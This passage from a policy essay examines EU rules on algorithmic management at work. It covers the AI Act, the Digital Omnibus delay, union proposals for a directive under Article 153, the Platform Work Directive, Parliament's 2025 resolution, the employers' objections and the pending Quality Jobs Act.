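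The critique's practical proposals are more persuasive. Workers' representatives should see the technical documentation for high-risk systems, because knowing a system's purpose and data matters more to workers than reading its code. Employers should assess risks together with representatives, as many already do for health and safety. Both proposals would make the notice under Article 26(7) more useful.

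In *Trustworthy and human-centric?*, published in the ETUI's journal *Transfer*, Özkiziltan and Landini (2025) reach a similar conclusion, though they don't speak for the institute. They argue that gaps in the Act will give technology companies more freedom over the design of workplace AI and reinforce the imbalance of power at work. They too call for a dedicated directive.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

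In November 2025, before most of these rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems at work were due to start.

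The main change for workers is that the duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Until then, employers do not have to give notice under Article 26(7), organise oversight under Article 26 or carry out impact assessments under Article 27. The right to an explanation is also likely to be of little use before then, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Meanwhile, the software is already widespread. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier cite an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers worked at firms that use automated tools to direct, monitor or assess staff. Some of these tools do not use AI, so the Act would not cover them.

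The legislators also weakened the duty on AI literacy, though less than the Commission wanted. The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Commission proposed that it and the member states merely encourage literacy. In Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025), Ponce Del Castillo objected that workers and unions would lose "a concrete legal hook". The final text still obliges companies to take measures that support literacy but, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), requires no specific outcome. A union can still ask an employer what it has done, but the union has a weaker case if the employer has organised a course and the staff still do not understand the system.

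Even the original duty was narrower than Ponce Del Castillo's idea of literacy. It covered people who operate or use AI on a company's behalf, such as a supervisor who reads a ranking of workers, but not the workers being ranked.

She had also warned that providers would no longer have to register the systems they exempt from the high-risk rules. The legislators kept the registration requirement, so both criticisms apply more to the Commission's proposal than to the law.

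Much of her criticism concerned a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which is not part of the July regulation. In Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), she called the whole package "deregulation through design" and considered the new definition of personal data its most dangerous element. Under that definition, data would not be personal for a company that cannot itself identify the people concerned. A software supplier that receives the warehouse's picking records with code numbers instead of names could then treat them as outside the GDPR, even though the employer can identify every worker. The Commission also proposed to let employers refuse more requests for access to data, and to allow automated decisions under a contract even when a person could make them. These changes could matter more to workers than the delay to the AI Act, because much of their present protection comes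 from the GDPR. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour-law commentary on the proposals, makes many of the same objections but questions whether anyone should have expected the GDPR or the AI Act to do what labour law does.

The longest dispute in the negotiations was over AI in products, and it held up an agreement in April 2026. Besides the uses in Annex III, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside check, or is itself such a product. A system that stops a warehouse robot when someone steps in front of it is a safety component. The legislators had to decide how far AI in machinery should come under the AI Act as well as the EU's machinery law, and how widely to define "safety component". When Parliament adopted its negotiating position, industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, welcomed the survival of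 the literacy duty but criticised amendments that weakened parts of the Act relevant to workers' safety.

The final regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation, according to its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machinery law gives workers some protection. From January 2027, according to Ponce Del Castillo and Taes, manufacturers must take account of risks that arise as a machine's behaviour evolves, and must reduce the psychological stress of working beside it. But these duties apply to manufacturers, not employers. Where machinery law alone covers the AI in a machine, the employer has no duty under Article 26(7) to tell workers about it before switching it on.

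## The proposed directive on AI at work and what became of it

Machinery law binds manufacturers, and the AI Act puts most of its duties on providers. A directive based on Article 153 TFEU would bind a warehouse operator as an employer, no matter who wrote its software or whether the software counts as AI.

### What Article 153 allows

Article 153 lists the fields of social policy in which the EU may act, among them health and safety, working conditions, and the information and consultation of workers. The EU may set minimum requirements in these fields, and member states may go further. A directive could therefore oblige a warehouse operator to consult workers' representatives before switching on ranking software, and a country whose works councils can already veto such software could keep that rule.

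Article 153 allows the EU to set these requirements only through directives, and the AI Act is a regulation. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes suggested that legislators could have given the Act a second legal basis for social issues, but this limit would have made Article 153 difficult to use. Ponce Del Castillo's earlier demand for a separate law therefore looks better founded.

The Treaty also restricts what a directive can contain. Article 153 excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the exclusion of pay as a bar on direct interference with pay levels, so the EU could not set a minimum bonus for pickers, but it could probably make the operator explain how software calculates one. Rules that require workers' consent are harder to pass than rules on consultation, because EU legislation on co-determination needs the unanimous support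 of national governments. A directive must also avoid burdens that would hold back small businesses.

The Commission must consult the social partners, meaning trade unions and employers' organisations at EU level, before it proposes anything under Article 153. It asks them first about the possible direction of EU action and then about its content. They may negotiate their own agreement instead.

### What Ponce Del Castillo wanted in it

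At the July 2021 webinar, according to Brave New Europe, Ponce Del Castillo named five things that a directive should contain:

- the employer's responsibility for managing AI systems so that they do not intrude on rights such as privacy and health and safety
- safeguards for workers' data, and algorithms that workers can understand
- a clear right to contest automated decisions
- "human in command" as a legal principle, with workers' representatives as well as bosses in command
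- a ban on algorithmic surveillance of workers

Adams-Prassl supported the point about responsibility with what he called a "control-accountability paradox". He argued that companies that controlled their workers more closely used to be more accountable for them, but that algorithms have increased control while accountability has been lost.

Another speaker, the former Uber driver James Farrar, showed why workers need data to contest a decision. When Farrar claimed the minimum wage in court, Uber argued that he cancelled about half the work it sent him. His data showed that he drove 90 hours a week and completed 1.5 jobs an hour. Uber's training documents recommended 1.4 to 1.6 jobs an hour, for a week of 40 to 60 hours.

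The ban on surveillance would have changed the most. Ponce Del Castillo used the term for systems that profile workers through biological, emotional and behavioural evaluation and make decisions on that basis. Taken literally, the ban could outlaw the warehouse's ranking software, which judges pickers by their behaviour and assigns shifts accordingly. A log of how many items left each shelf would still count as ordinary monitoring. She returned to this distinction in a 2024 chapter with Michele Molè. The line is hard to draw because a supervisor who reads a weekly tally and gives the fastest pickers the best shifts does much the same as the software.

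Her 2022 article for Social Europe, which lists seven shortcomings of the AI Act proposal and the GDPR, also proposes that employers assess a system's risks before deploying it. Workers' representatives would help decide how serious those risks are and what to do about them, for as long as the system is in use. In the warehouse, the pickers' representatives would have a say in which risks are acceptable, a judgement that the AI Act leaves to the supplier.

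She wanted to put this duty into the AI Act, which the legislators were still negotiating, rather than into a directive. In the same article she wrote that the EU could either add protective amendments to the Act or adopt workplace rules to complement the GDPR and the planned directive on platform work. She doubted that amendments would be enough, because they would have to change the Act's legal scope. She was right about risk assessment, since the final Act gives workers' representatives no right to take part in it.

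### How the ETUC adapted the idea

On 6 December 2022 the ETUC's executive committee adopted a resolution calling for a directive on "algorithmic systems at work" under Article 153. Its passage on AI literacy comes almost word for word from Ponce Del Castillo's 2022 article, which the resolution cites. The resolution also cites two of her ETUI briefs, from 2018 and 2020, on the need for regulation. It does not cite the 2021 brief in which she called for a directive, and it refers to a paper by Adams-Prassl and others for repeated impact assessments. So the ETUC clearly took its idea of AI literacy from her, but the origin of its call for a directive is less certain.

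Her proposals mainly concerned AI, though she often spoke of algorithms more generally. The ETUC wanted the directive to cover systems "with and without AI", provided that they process workers' data and affect their employment or training. This wider scope seems better, because a warehouse picker who loses shifts is harmed just as much by a program that follows fixed rules, and suppliers could not escape the directive by arguing about the definition of AI.

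Neither of her lists includes collective bargaining, although both give workers' representatives a role. The ETUC considers stronger bargaining rights a key element. It would bar employers from using algorithms to monitor workers unless they proved a justified interest and reached an agreement with a union or workers' representatives. An individual worker's consent would not be enough, because the employer has more power.

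This demand would be difficult to turn into EU law. It comes close to co-determination, for which the Treaty requires unanimity. It would also presumably make monitoring illegal in workplaces with no union or works council, because nobody there could sign the agreement. The ETUC also wanted unions involved when developers design a system, but a law on working conditions can influence developers mainly through what it allows employers to use.

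### Platform workers came first

The EU has already adopted rules of this kind for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which the Commission proposed in December 2021 and the legislators adopted in October 2024, has a chapter on algorithmic management. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

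Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging governments to do so. The directive covers only work through digital platforms. It lets a courier demand that a person review an automated suspension, but does not extend that right to warehouse employees whom software ranks in much the same way.

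### The European Parliament's request

In 2025 the European Parliament considered extending these protections to all workers. Its employment committee backed a resolution asking for a law by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. On 17 December the full Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

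The text that won the larger majority was weaker. The centre-right European People's Party had secured an amendment deleting the word "legislative", so Parliament asked only for a "proposal", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* explains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought this ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's internal deadlock over binding rules.

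The deletion fits badly with the rest of the European Parliament's resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Parliament names Article 153(2)(b) and the Treaty article on data protection as legal bases, and minimum requirements under Article 153(2)(b) can only be set by directive. Parliament also kept an annex with eleven recommendations on the proposal's contents, which are milder than the unions had wanted.

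| | Ponce Del Castillo, 2021 and 2022 | ETUC, 2022 | European Parliament, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI and algorithms at work | All algorithmic systems that process workers' data and affect them | Automated monitoring and decision-making systems |
| Before a system starts | Risk assessment with workers' representatives | Impact assessment with representatives | Consultation of representatives |
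| Monitoring | Ban on profiling workers to make decisions about them | Ban unless the employer has a justified interest and a collective agreement | Ban on processing certain data, such as emotional states, private messages and off-duty activity |
| Automated decisions | Right to contest them | Ban on fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship | A person must decide on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline |

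Under Parliament's version, the operator could keep the ranking software but would have to consult the pickers' representatives first, because the software affects task allocation and working time. The software could still assign shifts automatically, but a picker could ask for an explanation, and for a review if she believed the decision infringed her rights. If the review found an infringement, the operator would have to correct it, change or stop using the system where appropriate, and pay adequate compensation. The rota tool would probably be covered too, even if it only applied fixed rules.

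Parliament would also have labour inspectorates oversee these systems, and it would protect workers from retaliation for using their rights. But the employer would appoint the "human in command". Workers' representatives could request a review of a system they had good reason to think biased or harmful, which is much less than the shared command that Ponce Del Castillo described in 2021.

### The employers' case

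Six days before the vote, employers' and business groups asked Parliament to delete the word "legislative" and reject the annex. Parliament deleted the word but kept the annex. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) gives the groups' reasons (INL is Parliament's code for legislative requests). It lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, from the GDPR to the Working Time Directive. It argues that further rules would duplicate these laws, create legal confusion and slow the adoption of AI, harming productivity and well-paid jobs. The groups preferred guidance, dialogue between unions and employers, investment in training, and better enforcement of existing law.

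Aloisi and De Stefano, labour lawyers who warned in 2021 that the AI Act might become a ceiling on worker protection, have answered the claim that existing law is enough. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) points out that an employer can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The AI Act misses software outside its definition of AI, and the Platform Work Directive, which employers also cite, does not apply to conventional employment.

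Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the GDPR leaves open whether and when employers may use certain forms of monitoring. A directive could settle some of these questions, which might improve legal certainty.

The objection about duplication is stronger. A directive like the one Parliament proposed would require a notice and an explanation for the ranking software, in addition to those required by the AI Act. Parliament recognised the problem and asked the Commission to avoid overlaps and unnecessary burdens, especially for small firms. There would be far less overlap for the rota tool, because the AI Act imposes almost no requirements on it.

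The employers' statement gives no figures for compliance costs. Parliament's resolution helps their case by reporting that 64% of small and medium-sized firms call regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens their biggest problem. But that figure concerns regulation in general, so it is weak evidence about a law on algorithmic management.

According to the European Parliament, estimates of the share of companies using algorithmic management range from a quarter to 80%. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 26.5% of workers had a computer program monitoring their performance and 27.4% received tasks through a computer system. A Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized companies in October 2026, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management. That figure combines the two, so it does not show how many companies use algorithmic management.

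The resolution has better evidence on transparency. More than half of employers and managers said they had told staff about the digital tools in use, but fewer than half of employed people said anyone had told them. Only 18% of employed people said they had received a detailed explanation. In an OECD survey, 60% of managers believed that algorithmic management improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had some concern about the tools. The most common concern, shared by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

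Aloisi and De Stefano also cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that links algorithmic performance monitoring to job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link may not be causal, because employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already stressful.

An OECD experiment in three German firms is more relevant to the employers' argument. In it, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. If this holds more widely, a duty to consult need not reduce productivity. But three firms are a very small sample, and Germany has a long tradition of works councils. Managers who consult only because the law requires it may get different results.

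### The Quality Jobs Act

The directive's best chance now is the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. The act may turn out to be several laws. The Commission's first consultation of the social partners ran from 4 December 2025, shortly before Parliament's vote, to 29 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Quality Jobs Roadmap highlights key role of social partners and social dialogue* (2025). Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations replied. The ETUC asked for binding law on algorithmic management, among other subjects, while BusinessEurope (2026) answered that quality jobs are a result of competitiveness.

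In March 2026 the Commission replied to Parliament. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called the reply "real doublespeak". The Commission repeated its general commitment to answer such resolutions with a legislative act, subject to the consultation. On algorithmic management, however, it stressed enforcing and clarifying existing law, with "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. This is close to what the employers wanted, though it leaves room for a directive.

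The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The Commission said it wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. In a statement on industriAll Europe's website, the ETUC insisted on binding law and complained that the Commission often offered non-legislative action as an option.

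According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the Commission had still not confirmed in August whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. The choice could matter a good deal, because in a single directive governments and members of Parliament could trade the rules on algorithms for concessions elsewhere.

Some unions care more about those other areas. On 1 December 2026, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. EFBWW and the federations for food and transport workers said they would judge the act solely by whether it contains binding and ambitious rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. Their published demands did not mention algorithmic management, even though the transport federation represents workers in logistics.

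Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission does not appear to have published it by 5 December, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of Parliament's annex the chapter contains. Aloisi and De Stefano want the chapter to include a duty to suspend harmful systems and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems, because workers who hear of a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it.

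Even a strong proposal would take years to come into effect. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for member states to put it into national law. On the same timetable, employers would have to comply with the new rules from the end of 2031, four years after the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems at work begin.
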